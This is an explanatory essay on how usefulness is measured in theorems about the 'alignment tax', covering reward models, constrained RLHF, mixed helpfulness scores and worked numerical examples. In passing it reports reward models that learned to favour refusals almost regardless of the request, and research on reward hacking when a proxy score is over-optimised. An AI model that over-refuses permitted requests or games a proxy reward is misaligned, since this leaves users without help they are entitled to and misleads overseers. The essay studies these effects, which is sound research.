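# Reward-model helpfulness scores and task success as measures of utility in safety trade-off theorems

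## What a safety trade-off theorem says and where usefulness enters it

A safety trade-off theorem is a mathematical result about how much usefulness a language model loses as it is made safer. It uses one quantity to represent safety and another to represent usefulness. Under assumptions about the model or its training, it then gives the minimum or maximum loss of usefulness as safety improves. Developers sometimes find that safety training, meaning further training that makes harmful responses rarer, has made a model worse at something else. A theorem could show whether better methods would remove that loss or whether some of it is unavoidable.

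The utility measure is the quantity that represents usefulness. Authors have chosen very different measures, and a single request is enough to show how much the choice matters.

### One request, three answers

A person asks an assistant which household cleaning products give off poisonous gas when they mix. The request is dual-use because most people who ask want to avoid an accident, but a few may want to make the gas. The assistant can comply in full, give a safe partial answer, or refuse. A full answer names the products, the reaction and the quantities that make the most gas. A partial answer lists the products to keep apart, the symptoms of exposure and what to do after an accident, but leaves out quantities.

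Suppose the model gave the full answer before safety training and gives the partial answer after it. How much usefulness did the training cost?

A judge who considers only how well each response serves the request, ignoring harm, will report a loss, because the person now gets less of the answer. This judge measures harm-blind helpfulness. A judge told to pick the response that a good assistant ought to give may well prefer the partial answer, and on that judge's scores the training made the model more useful. Scores that are labelled helpfulness but also reflect judgments of harm are mixed helpfulness scores. An examiner whose answer key lists the dangerous combinations passes both responses and reports no change. An examiner who sets mathematics problems also reports no change, because the test never includes the request.

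If the training goes too far and the model refuses, the judge who ignores harm reports a larger loss, and the examiner with the answer key, who saw no difference before, now marks a failure. The judge who weighs harm could still rank the refusal above the full answer, and the mathematics score stays the same. None of these assessments is mistaken, so we can't say how much usefulness the training removed without first defining usefulness.

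Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) illustrate the same split in *Safe RLHF*, a paper on training with separate scores for help and harm. Their example is a much nastier request, on how to become a serial killer. They expect annotators who rank the responses for helpfulness to prefer the complete and well-structured answer, and annotators who rank them for harmlessness to prefer the refusal. The ranking that goes into a score therefore depends on which quality the annotators were asked to judge.

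### How a reward model gets its scores

The most common way to turn such judgments into a number is to use a reward model, also called a preference model, which is a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score. In the standard training procedure, a language model writes two responses to the same prompt and an annotator picks the better one. After many such choices, an optimiser adjusts the network until its scores predict them. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes this procedure before proposing a simpler alternative.

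The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, a statistical model of paired comparisons. For two responses a and b to the same prompt,

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here r(a) is the score of response a, and the logistic function σ turns a difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead gives about 73%, and a two-point lead gives about 88%. Training minimises the average of −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) over the collected pairs, which falls as the preferred responses' scores rise relative to those of the rejected ones.

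The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding ten points to the score of every response to the cleaning-products question doesn't change the predicted choices. Rafailov and colleagues therefore treat two reward functions as equivalent if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. Such functions give the same preference probabilities and the same best model when a developer trains against them in the usual way. By convention, developers often shift the scores so that they average zero.

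Reward scores therefore cannot be compared across prompts. A response that scores 3 on the cleaning-products question is not necessarily better than one that scores 2 on a request for a poem. A claim that safety training reduced the reward by 10% is also meaningless, because the percentage depends on an arbitrary zero point. The change in average reward on the same prompts before and after training is meaningful, because the arbitrary amount is in both averages and cancels. So a reward model can supply a utility measure for a trade-off theorem, provided that the theorem concerns differences.

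The formula also does not represent the annotator's reasons. r(a) goes up whether annotators preferred a because it was more complete or because b was dangerous. Whether a learned reward measures harm-blind helpfulness or a mix of helpfulness and safety therefore depends on the labels, and cannot be determined from the mathematics alone.

### The constrained training problem

Much formal work on safety and usefulness starts from one optimisation problem, which sets a limit on a second score, the cost c, that measures how harmful a response is. A cost model can be trained on comparisons in the same way as a reward model, but comparisons alone leave its zero point arbitrary, which would make the limit meaningless. Dai and colleagues therefore had crowdworkers mark each response as safe or unsafe as well as comparing pairs. Extra terms in the training loss then push the costs of unsafe responses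 above zero and those of safe responses below it. They do not fix a zero point for their reward model, which does not need one.

With both scores in hand, the problem reads as follows, in the form that Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, give it:

maximise over π: E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

subject to: E[c(x, y)] ≤ τ

The candidate model π assigns a probability to each response y given a prompt x. E is the average over prompts and π's responses to them. The starting model is π_ref. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(π ‖ π_ref), measures how far the candidate has moved from the starting model. It is zero if the two assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the candidate favours responses that the starting model would rarely give. The KL penalty β sets how much each unit of that movement counts against the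 reward, and τ is the limit on average cost.

Dai and colleagues first require every response to stay below the limit, but they find this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limit the expected cost instead. This is a real concession, because many harmless responses can offset a few harmful ones in the average.

Usefulness enters this problem through the reward r, and arguably also through the KL term. Rafailov and colleagues justify that term by arguing that the reward model is accurate only near the responses it learned from, and that a model free to drift would collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. But in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) describe the divergence as a proxy for how much of the starting model's general capability survives. On that reading, the problem already has two measures of utility: a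 learned score for response quality and a distance that stands in for everything the score misses.

The usual way to solve such a problem is to replace the limit with a penalty λc, where the safety multiplier λ is zero or greater. Training then maximises the net reward r − λc, less the same KL penalty. For a fixed λ, the best model's probability for each response is the starting model's probability multiplied by e^((r − λc)/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. If one response's net reward is one point higher than another's, its probability relative to the other grows by a factor of about 2.7 when β = 1 and about 22,000 when β = 0.1, so a weak KL penalty permits very large shifts from the starting model.

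Chittepu and colleagues show that the average cost of the best model never rises as λ rises, so a simple search can find the right λ. If the best model at λ = 0 already meets the limit, λ stays at zero. Otherwise, the search raises λ until the average cost falls to τ. They call the resulting value a "shadow price for harmfulness", borrowing a term from economics, because tightening the limit slightly lowers the best attainable value of the objective by about λ times the amount of tightening.

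In a sense, that is the usefulness given up for safety, which a trade-off theorem is meant to measure, but it is in units of r. Tightening the limit can never raise the maximum, because it rules out some models and lets in no new ones. This would be true even if r were a table of random numbers, so it reveals almost nothing about usefulness. It also doesn't apply to average reward without the KL term, which can rise under a tighter limit if the less harmful responses also tend to score well. A theorem becomes informative about usefulness when it gives the size of the loss and when r, or whatever replaces it, is a good measure of usefulness.

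### The alignment tax and its open slot

The usual name for the loss is the alignment tax, or safety tax. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, write it as a subtraction:

alignment tax = Φ(model before safety training) − Φ(model after safety training),

where Φ is an evaluation metric and both models face the same set of tests. A positive tax means that the score fell. A negative tax means that it rose.

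The definition specifies everything except Φ, which can be any metric on any set of tests. All four judges in the cleaning-products story could use this formula to compute an alignment tax, and they would report a loss, a gain and two zeros. Sun and colleagues use an average over six test sets that covers factual knowledge, instruction following and robustness. One of the six is called HHH, short for helpful, honest and harmless, so even an average labeled "general capability" may include some judgment of harm. They also list benchmark sensitivity among the possible sources of the tax, along with training problems such as poor data and badly calibrated refusals.

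Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, complains that researchers use the term loosely for any lost capability and measure it as a difference in benchmark scores, without a mathematical account of what they are measuring. The complaint is fair, but a more precise theory does not by itself settle which measure to use. Monteiro Paes and colleagues consider a model trained on one reward and scored with another, r′. They prove that when training reaches its optimum, the average of r′ changes by exactly the covariance, across the starting model's responses to a prompt, between r′ and the factor by which training multiplied each response's probability. The average therefore rises if training favours responses with high r′ and falls if it favours those with low r′. This holds for any r′ with finite averages, so the same trained model can show a tax on one measure and a gain on another.

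Four kinds of utility measure recur in the formal work.

- Learned reward: Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive how far the average score from a reward model can rise for a given KL divergence from the starting model.
- Probability of a correct answer: Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, define helpfulness as the model's probability of answering a query correctly, and bound it when someone alters the model's internal activations to make it behave better.
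- Loss on capability data: Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, measure how much worse a model predicts the target outputs of a task such as coding than the best possible model would.
- A direction in representation space: Young represents each capability by the direction in which a small change to the model's internal activations would raise a chosen capability metric fastest.

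The list is not exhaustive. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) set up a game in which an AI gives public advice that both a defender and an attacker can use. Helpfulness in this game is how much the advice benefits the defender.

Whether an answer to a chemistry question is correct does not depend on who asks it. A learned reward may include a judgment of harm, and only the labels used to train each paper's reward can show whether it does. The question is how much the size of the alignment tax, and even its sign, depends on which of these quantities is used to measure usefulness. A second question is whether experiments that score safety-trained models by preference models, capability benchmarks and completed tasks disagree in the way the theory predicts.

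## How annotators' safety judgments get into a helpfulness score

A helpfulness score is mixed if its labels include judgments of harm, which can happen in three ways. Annotators may weigh help against harm themselves and give one overall preference. A developer may collect separate judgments of help and harm and then train one model on both. Or the definition of helpfulness may give credit for a good refusal.

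### One overall preference

OpenAI built InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, from GPT-3. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors, who ranked four to nine responses to each prompt from best to worst. Every pair of responses in a ranking became a training comparison for a single reward model, with no separate score for harm.

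The contractors followed two different rules for requests where help and harm conflict. They put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when labelling the training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first when judging the finished models. Under the evaluation rule, a more helpful response could be preferred only if it was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task was outside high-stakes areas such as medical or legal advice.

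Ouyang and colleagues did not put harmlessness first during training because that would have meant teaching the model to refuse, and they had not settled how to do that. Applications differ in how much risk they carry, and a model trained to refuse might start refusing innocent requests. They put safety and truth first in evaluation because those were what they "really care about".

The simplest mixed score is h − γc, where h is harm-blind helpfulness, c is the cost of the harm and the safety weight γ sets how much each unit of cost counts. In these terms, the InstructGPT project trained with a small γ and evaluated with a large one. In the evaluation, labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, judging overall quality with a high priority on safety. The project's reward score is much closer to harm-blind helpfulness. Both measures are called human preference,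 so the term alone doesn't show which kind of score a paper is using.

Even the training labels reflected some concern about harm. Ouyang and colleagues chose contractors who were good at spotting sensitive content and asked them to keep in mind that users implicitly want responses free of bias and toxicity. But the prompts came mostly from customers with ordinary tasks, and several kinds of harmful output appeared too rarely to compare models on them. The labels seem to have taught the model little about refusing requests. When the researchers explicitly asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's, as one would expect from a reward that prioritizes fulfilling the request.

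### Helpful and harmless data in one model

Anthropic collected separate data on helpfulness and harmlessness for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with language models. In some conversations they asked for help and chose the more helpful response at each step. In others they tried to provoke harmful output, a practice called red-teaming, and chose the more harmful response. A developer then has to reverse the red-teaming choices so that the less harmful response counts as the preferred one. Bai and colleagues used this method to explore bad behaviour thoroughly, but they concede that it is probably a poor way to teach good behaviour.

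The mixing happens if a developer trains one reward model on both sets. A short calculation shows what comes out. Suppose that a share p of the comparisons record which response is more helpful, that the rest record which is less harmful, and that both kinds cover the same sorts of prompt. Let h and c be the scores that would fit each kind alone. Then response a beats response b in the pooled data with probability

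P(a preferred to b) = p · σ(Δh) + (1 − p) · σ(−Δc),

where Δh and Δc are the differences between a and b in helpfulness and cost, and σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry formula. For small differences σ(z) is roughly 1/2 + z/4, so the reward that fits the pooled data satisfies

Δr ≈ p · (Δh − γΔc), with γ = (1 − p)/p.

The safety weight is one third when there are three comparisons about help for every one about harm, and one when there are equal numbers of each. It depends on how many comparisons of each kind the developer happened to collect, not on a choice by any annotator. The factor p in front also shrinks the differences in helpfulness, so a pooled model should separate good answers from bad ones less sharply than a model trained only on comparisons about help.

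Anthropic's data violate one of these assumptions because the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons come from different conversations. A network that can distinguish red-team prompts from others could score responses to them on harmlessness and all other responses on helpfulness. Its safety weight would then be near zero for a request for a poem and very large for a request for bomb-making instructions. Dual-use requests, such as the cleaning-products question, fall between the two sets, and their scores would depend on which set they resemble more.

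Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, tested the effect of pooling by training reward models on the helpful half of Anthropic's data, the harmless half, and both. They used three sizes of model from each of two small families, SmolLM2 and GPT-2, and trained each combination of model and data with three random seeds, giving 54 reward models. They then measured how often each model scored the correct response highest on reward-model benchmarks. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, for some of the tests they class as helpfulness. The last row is the plain average of all 17 such tests, calculated from their figures.

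| Test | Trained on helpful data | Trained on harmless data | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, hard pairs | 95.6 | 15.9 | 94.2 |
| MT-Bench, easy pairs | 79.2 | 36.3 | 72.0 |
| LLMBar, natural | 61.4 | 44.4 | 57.2 |
| LLMBar, adversarial (neighbour) | 23.5 | 74.3 | 21.4 |
| Average of 17 tests | 51.3 | 43.9 | 50.3 |

The harmless-only models scored the better answer higher in only 16% of the AlpacaEval pairs, well below the roughly 50% expected from a score unrelated to helpfulness. The likely reason appears in their results on XSTest, a benchmark that checks whether models refuse requests they ought to answer. They were right 98.7% of the time where refusal was correct and 5.8% of the time where answering was correct, so they scored the refusal higher almost regardless of the request. They seem to have learned from the harmlessness labels to favor refusals rather than to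 judge harm, and any score that incorporates those labels may have the same bias.

The same models did far better than the helpful-only ones on the adversarial LLMBar tests, which pair a response that follows the instruction with one that looks good but doesn't. Tanwar and Atanasova take this as a sign that harmlessness training makes a reward model more robust to deception. A simpler possible explanation is that these models mark down attractive answers, so they do well wherever the attractive answer is wrong. The two columns of scores are close to mirror images on several tests, which fits this explanation.

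Tanwar and Atanasova mainly conclude that pooled models often do worse than specialised ones, though on helpfulness the loss is small, about one point on average. They also report behavioural retention, the share of items that at least one specialised model got right and the pooled model also got right. It averages 0.57 on the helpfulness tests and 0.62 on the safety tests. These averages are low partly because the pooled model is compared with whichever specialist did better on each item, even where the specialists favour opposite answers. On the adversarial LLMBar test in the table, the harmless-only models were right on about 74% of items and the pooled models on 21%, so retention could hardly have exceeded 0.29, and the reported figure is 0.24. The pooled models had lost very little of what the helpful-only models could do on that test, but they had not picked up the harmless-only models'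 tendencies.

Even when the pooled model ranked two responses correctly, its scores were closer to zero than the specialised models' scores. The calculation above predicts some shrinkage of this kind. Because of this shrinkage, a one-point change in a pooled reward may not represent the same change in helpfulness as a one-point change in a helpful-only reward.

Tanwar and Atanasova also identified the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation on helpful data in the helpful-only model, and the 10% with the highest average activation on harmless data in the harmless-only model. Setting the harmlessness neurons to zero cut the harmless-only model's accuracy on safety tests by 12 points and slightly raised its accuracy on helpfulness tests. Setting the helpfulness neurons to zero in the helpful-only model lowered its scores on helpfulness tests by 7 points and improved its results on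 safety tests. Nearly half of the neurons are on both lists. Copying the activations of these shared neurons from the helpful-only model into the pooled model moved its scores in one direction, and copying them from the harmless-only model moved the scores in the opposite direction.

Two random lists of 10% would share about a tenth of their members, so the overlap is well above chance. Part of it may be trivial, though, because all three models started from the same network and some neurons are highly active on any text. The copying experiment is better evidence. It suggests that a pooled model doesn't compute separate helpfulness and harm scores and then subtract one from the other. If so, nobody could recover h by reading out the right part of the network.

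Anthropic's dataset is still heavily used. Tanwar and Atanasova count over 28,000 downloads a month and more than 500 public reward models trained on it, though some of those models may have used only one of its two halves.

### A refusal that counts as help

OpenAI's later work changes the definition of help itself. For GPT-5, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, replaced training that taught the model when to refuse with training that scores whatever it finally writes. Two reward models each give a response a number between 0 and 1. The safety score s is 1 for a response that fully complies with OpenAI's content policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and something in between for minor or borderline ones. The helpfulness score h covers two kinds of help. Direct helpfulness is how far the response does what the user asked. Indirect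 helpfulness is how well it supports the user's wellbeing and underlying goals, for example by explaining a refusal clearly and suggesting a safe alternative. A response gets a high h if it does well on either. The reward is the product of the two scores:

r = h · s

In an example with invented numbers, the full answer to the cleaning-products question might get h = 0.95 and s = 0.2, for a reward of 0.19. The safe partial answer might get h = 0.7 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.7. A flat refusal might get h = 0.1 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.1. If the refusal includes an explanation and refers the user to the warnings on the labels and a poison helpline, h and the reward might both rise to 0.6.

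Safety enters the reward most obviously when the helpfulness score h is multiplied by the safety score s. This is stricter than subtracting γc, because a response with a safety score of zero gets zero reward however helpful it is. When both scores are positive, the logarithm of the reward is log h + log s, which has the form h − γc with log h in place of h, −log s in place of c, and γ = 1.

Safety judgments enter h less obviously. Its definition doesn't mark a response down for being dangerous, so the full answer keeps its 0.95, but the refusal's score rises from 0.1 to 0.6 if it is a good one. Someone who assumed that OpenAI's h ignores harm, on the grounds that a separate model handles safety, would therefore find a much smaller gap between answering and refusing than a user who wanted the answer would.

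For evaluation, Yuan and colleagues had a language model grade helpfulness on a different scale, from 1 to 4, and instructed it not to bring in its own view of safety. A flat refusal gets 1, safety education gets 2, a partial answer or a useful alternative gets 3, and a full answer gets 4. This scale is closer to ignoring harm, although it still scores safety education above a flat refusal. They then averaged the grades over safe responses only. Harm therefore still affects the average, because it excludes unsafe responses that fully answered a dangerous question and would have earned a 4. On malicious prompts, the new training raised this average by more than a point over otherwise matched refusal training.

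Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy or its definition of helpfulness also tended to find the new model's responses more helpful. They compared responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour and answered separate questions about safety, helpfulness and the balance between the two. In the matched comparison, they found the new model's response more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained model's 30% of the time, and the rest were ties. They judged 90% of the new model's responses safe, against 87% of the refusal-trained model's. But they answered all the questions on one form, so their opinions about safety may have partly influenced their answers about helpfulness.

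### Whether separate labels keep harm out

Dai and colleagues collected separate helpfulness and harmlessness rankings for their Safe RLHF method so that concerns about harm would not affect the helpfulness labels. They followed the protocol that Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) used for *BeaverTails*, a dataset of answers to red-team prompts. Annotators first decide whether a question and its answer together pose a risk in any of 14 categories, such as privacy violation or terrorism. They then rank the answers to each question twice, once for harmlessness and once for helpfulness.

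Under the guidance for the helpfulness ranking, annotators should leave out safety, law and morality and judge only whether the answer gets "the job done". If someone asks for a crime plan, the more detailed and workable plan is the more helpful one. Annotators should also leave out correctness, so a specific and persuasive answer that happens to be wrong can outrank a correct one. A reward model trained on these labels therefore comes close to measuring harm-blind helpfulness, but it doesn't measure task success. Ji and colleagues are not entirely consistent about correctness, since elsewhere they call a drug recipe helpful partly because it is accurate.

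Under the harmlessness guidance, a bare refusal is safe, but an answer that adds advice, facts and legal grounds ranks as safer. OpenAI's reward counts much the same quality as indirect helpfulness. A refusal with good advice therefore earns a better harmlessness score under the first protocol and a better helpfulness score under OpenAI's. This difference alone would make it misleading to compare "helpfulness" across the two.

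At first, annotators could not follow the instruction, and Ji and colleagues rejected every batch of labels in the first two weeks. Over two months, annotators' agreement with the researchers rose from 60–70% to around 90%, which the researchers attribute largely to breaking the safety judgment into simple yes-or-no questions. Dai and colleagues expected crowdworkers to struggle with what they call "artificially decoupled" preferences, and wrote guides to help them.

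Labeling helpfulness and safety separately did make the labels more consistent. In the Safe RLHF data, two annotators agreed on 69.0% of helpfulness comparisons and 66.5% of safety comparisons, against 61.7% when they gave one overall preference. If every comparison has a right answer and annotators make independent mistakes, 69.0% agreement means that each annotator is right about 81% of the time, and 61.7% means about 74%. But greater consistency doesn't show that the helpfulness labels ignore harm, because annotators who all marked down dangerous answers would also agree with each other.

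A better test is whether the helpfulness scores correlate with the safety labels. Ji and colleagues plot one against the other and report no significant correlation, but this doesn't clearly show that annotators ignored harm. On red-team prompts, the unsafe answer often gives the user what they asked for and the safe answer is often a refusal, so annotators who ignored harm should rate unsafe answers as more helpful on average. The lack of correlation could mean that few of the safe answers were refusals, which is plausible given that the answers came from Alpaca-7B, a model with little safety training. It could also mean that annotators marked down the harmful answers just enough to cancel the difference.

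The plot can't distinguish between these explanations, partly because it combines reward scores from different prompts, which are not comparable. It would be more informative to count how often annotators marked an unsafe answer as more helpful than a safe answer to the same prompt, with refusals counted separately. If they regularly marked refusals as more helpful than detailed answers to the same harmful request, the attempt to separate helpfulness from harmlessness would have failed. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), which presents a larger dataset from the same group, still describes the two attributes as "coupled", even though it labels them separately.

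Safety judgments can also enter a helpfulness score at the evaluation stage. Ji and colleagues trained one model with separate helpfulness and harmlessness scores and another on a single ranking that combined the two, then had GPT-4 compare each with Alpaca-7B. The first model won 86% of comparisons on helpfulness and 83% on harmlessness, while the second won 65% and 69%. The difference can't be attributed to separate labels alone, because the two models also differed in their training algorithm. The grading prompt printed in the paper also instructs GPT-4 to rate harmlessness, helpfulness and detail together and to prioritise harmlessness. If that prompt produced the helpfulness figures, they partly reflect harmlessness, even for the model trained with separate labels.

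### Should a helpfulness score ignore harm?

There is a serious case for counting safety in a helpfulness score. People ask for help because they want something to go well. Someone who asks about cleaning products probably wants to avoid an accident, so an answer that leads them to produce toxic gas has not helped. A developer is also responsible for how a response affects other people, and so wants a score for the response as a whole. Ouyang and colleagues ranked their finished models that way for this reason. Crowdworkers' trouble with separate rankings also suggests that people don't naturally judge helpfulness without considering harm.

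Annotators' overall preference is arguably a better guide than a harm-blind score for choosing which of two models to release, provided that the annotators share the developer's priorities. Even a harm-blind score should count some harm to the user, because an answer that poisons a person who wanted to avoid poisoning has failed to do what they asked. That argument does not apply to harm to others. A detailed reply to the request about becoming a serial killer does what the person asked very well, and it is a bad reply because of the harm it could do to other people.

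Overall preference is also less well defined than its defenders suggest. When Dai and colleagues asked annotators for a single overall judgment, they agreed least often, and the share of labels that researchers approved fell from at least 90% to below 80%. People differ in how much help they would give up to avoid a given harm. A reward model trained on their overall preferences averages over those differences, so its single score includes a safety weight that nobody stated.

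The stronger objection is that a score mixing helpfulness with safety can hide the trade-off between them. A theorem or experiment on that trade-off has to compare the usefulness the user loses with the safety everyone gains. A mixed score combines the two, so it may not fall when a model becomes safer but less useful. Such a score can still be an excellent training target.

Developers can collect both separate labels for help and harm and a single overall label. They can combine separate scores using any safety weight, but they can't recover the separate scores from a mixed score alone. PKU-SafeRLHF contains both separate and overall rankings. Where the same pairs of answers have both kinds of label, a researcher could fit the overall preference to the separate scores to estimate how much weight annotators implicitly gave to safety.

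## How a safety-laden helpfulness score changes the calculated tax

A score that mixes helpfulness with safety can hide the trade-off between them if it penalises harm heavily enough. To calculate how heavily it must penalise harm, we start from the constrained training problem, in which a developer maximises average reward minus a KL penalty while keeping average cost below a limit.

### The loss that any constraint causes

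Without the limit, the best model is the one that maximises E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref). Call this quantity the objective and call that model π_r. Every other model does worse on the objective, and *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026), a paper on training against imperfect rewards, proves exactly how much worse. In the notation used here, a model π falls short of the maximum by

β · KL(π ‖ π_r).

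Any safety limit that changes the model therefore lowers the objective. This is true whatever r measures, so we can learn little about the model's usefulness from the drop alone.

The guarantee also covers only the objective that the developer has already maximised. The unconstrained model doesn't generally maximise other measures, so for those the formula doesn't determine even the sign of the tax.

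### How fast any other measure rises or falls

To see what happens to another measure, start with the formula for the best model at a given safety multiplier λ, written here with its rescaling factor Z_λ(x):

π_λ(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^((r − λc)/β) / Z_λ(x),

*One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) and *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) build training methods on this formula. The rest is an elementary calculation rather than a published theorem, though some published results are close to it.

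Take the logarithm of the formula and differentiate it with respect to λ. The result is −c/β plus a term that is the same for every response to the prompt. Because the probabilities always sum to one, their changes must cancel out, which fixes that term at E[c]/β, where E is the average over the current model's responses to the prompt. So

d/dλ log π_λ(y|x) = −(c − E[c]) / β.

Raising λ therefore takes probability away from responses that cost more than the model's current average for that prompt and gives it to responses that cost less. Now let u be any measure of a response. Its average is the sum of u times the probability of each response, so it changes at the rate

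d/dλ E[u] = −E[u · (c − E[c])] / β = −Cov(u, c) / β.

The covariance is taken across the model's responses to a single prompt, and the rate for a set of prompts is the average over those prompts. The arbitrary constant in each prompt's Bradley-Terry scores therefore cancels.

If the more harmful responses to a prompt tend to score higher on the utility score u, making the model safer lowers the average of u, and this drop is the tax; if they tend to score lower, the average rises. Even a helpfulness score that ignores harm can rise when the model is made safer. For example, an assistant that sometimes insults people who ask for directions will become more helpful when it stops.

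Huang and colleagues prove the special case in which u is the safety score itself. The covariance then becomes a variance, which can't be negative, so average cost never rises with λ. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues derive the same kind of expression for a method that leaves the model unchanged and picks one of several sampled responses, favouring those with high scores on an imperfect proxy. As the method favours high scores more strongly, true quality changes at a rate given by its covariance with the proxy. They recommend stopping where that covariance reaches zero, because beyond that point true quality falls as the proxy score rises. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a lower bound on how much the true reward improves when a developer optimises a proxy that correlates with it.

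For a mixed score, u = h − γc, the covariance splits into two parts:

d/dλ E[h − γc] = (γ · Var(c) − Cov(h, c)) / β.

The tax on the mixed score disappears when the penalty for harm, γ, equals Cov(h, c) / Var(c), and the score rises with safety training when γ is larger. With several prompts, the covariance and variance are each averaged over prompts before the division. The ratio is the slope of the line that best fits helpfulness against cost. If cost can only be 0 or 1, the ratio is the average helpfulness of the harmful responses minus that of the harmless ones, so the mixed score hides the tax once γ exceeds that difference.

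### The cleaning-products request in numbers

For the earlier question about cleaning products and poisonous gas, suppose the full answer has h = 2 and c = 1, the safe partial answer has h = 1 and c = 0, and a refusal has h = 0 and c = 0. The starting model gives each of the three responses with equal probability, β is 1, and the developer trains on h.

At λ = 0 the three responses have weights e², e and 1, so the model gives the full answer 66.5% of the time, the partial answer 24.5% and a refusal 9.0%. At λ = 2 the penalty cancels the full answer's helpfulness, so the weights are 1, e and 1, and the probabilities are 21.2%, 57.6% and 21.2%. Every row of the table compares these two models.

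| Measure | λ = 0 | λ = 2 | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm-blind helpfulness, h | 1.575 | 1.000 | 0.575 |
| Mixed score, h − c | 0.910 | 0.788 | 0.122 |
| Mixed score, h − 1.5c | 0.577 | 0.682 | −0.105 |
| Task success, only the full answer passes | 0.665 | 0.212 | 0.453 |
| Task success, full and partial answers pass | 0.910 | 0.788 | 0.122 |

The harmless responses have an average helpfulness of 0.73, which is 1.27 less than the full answer's, so the threshold for γ is 1.27. The threshold is the same at every λ because raising λ doesn't change how often the model gives a partial answer relative to a refusal. In general, the threshold can change with λ. Over a whole training run, the equivalent figure is the fall in average h divided by the fall in average c, which here is 0.575 / 0.453, also 1.27.

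Task success shows a tax under both pass marks, with the model losing two thirds of its successes under the strict mark and about an eighth under the lenient one. The lenient figures equal those for h − c because a safety weight of 1 lowers the full answer's score to that of the partial answer. A pass mark can be as safety-laden as a preference score. If the rubric failed any answer containing quantities, measured task success would improve from 0.245 to 0.576.

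Refusals also become more than twice as common, although nothing in the reward favours them. Under the formula, the probability that the full answer loses goes to the other responses in proportion to their existing probabilities. A developer who wanted all of it to go to the partial answer would need a larger reward gap between partial answers and refusals.

### The model used for comparison

Now suppose the developer trains on a mixed reward, r = h − γc, instead of h. Adding the safety multiplier λ makes the net reward h − (γ + λ)c. The safety weight γ and the multiplier λ have the same effect, so this developer's models lie on the same curve as before but start further along it.

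With γ = 1.5, average h has already fallen to 1.121 when λ is zero. Raising λ to 0.5 then produces the final model in the table. If a researcher compares the models before and after that step with a perfect measure of harm-blind helpfulness, they will report a tax of 0.121. The full drop in average h, from the model trained on h alone to the same final model, is 0.575, so nearly four fifths of it happened before the measurement began. A good evaluation measure can't correct this unless the researcher also has a model trained on helpfulness alone for comparison.

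The average mixed reward rises during that last step, from 0.660 to 0.682, even though the developer had trained the model to maximise the mixed reward minus the KL penalty. This is consistent with the guarantee about the objective, because the KL divergence also rises and the objective as a whole falls from 0.582 to 0.559.

Comparing the final model with the original starting model has the opposite problem. The starting model gives the three responses equally often, so its average h is 1.000, the same as the final model's. The calculated tax is zero because the gain from training on helpfulness and the loss from the safety penalty cancel.

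Huang and colleagues got a similar result when they trained versions of Alpaca-7B. At λ = 0.75, both helpfulness and safety scores were visibly better than before training. But among the trained versions, those with a larger λ tended to be safer and less helpful. Whether safety appears to reduce helpfulness therefore depends on whether a trained version is compared with the original model or with the other trained versions.

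Their experiment also tests whether real training follows the formula. They drew 128 responses from the starting model to each of 1,000 prompts, scored them, and used the scores to predict how much safer the model would become at each λ. The models they trained came close to those predictions. One could reweight the same responses to predict the change in any other measure before training, and it would be useful to see this done for task success.

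If the formula holds approximately, the fall in helpfulness at larger λ means the more harmful responses to a prompt had higher helpfulness scores on average. This is some evidence that the annotators behind those scores at least partly followed their instruction to ignore harm.

### No tax where every answer is harmless

On a mathematics problem, every answer, right or wrong, has the same cost. The penalty therefore multiplies every answer's probability by the same factor. Rescaling the probabilities to sum to one cancels that factor, so the best model for that prompt is the same at every λ. The covariance of anything with a constant is zero, so the predicted tax is zero whether a reward model or an answer key scores the answers.

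*BSO* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) proves a result with the same consequence. It labels unsafe responses 1 and safe ones 0, and writes the relative probability of two responses in the best safe model as a product of three factors: their relative probability in the starting model, the odds that annotators find one more helpful than the other (raised to the power 1/β), and a safety correction. When both responses have the same safety label, the correction is 1, however large the penalty.

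The prediction of no tax assumes that training can set the model's behaviour on each prompt without affecting its behaviour on any other. Real networks use the same parameters for all prompts, so an update that teaches a model to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions can also change how it does algebra. If a safety-trained model does worse at mathematics, then under this theory the cause can't be a conflict between help and harm on the mathematics problems themselves.

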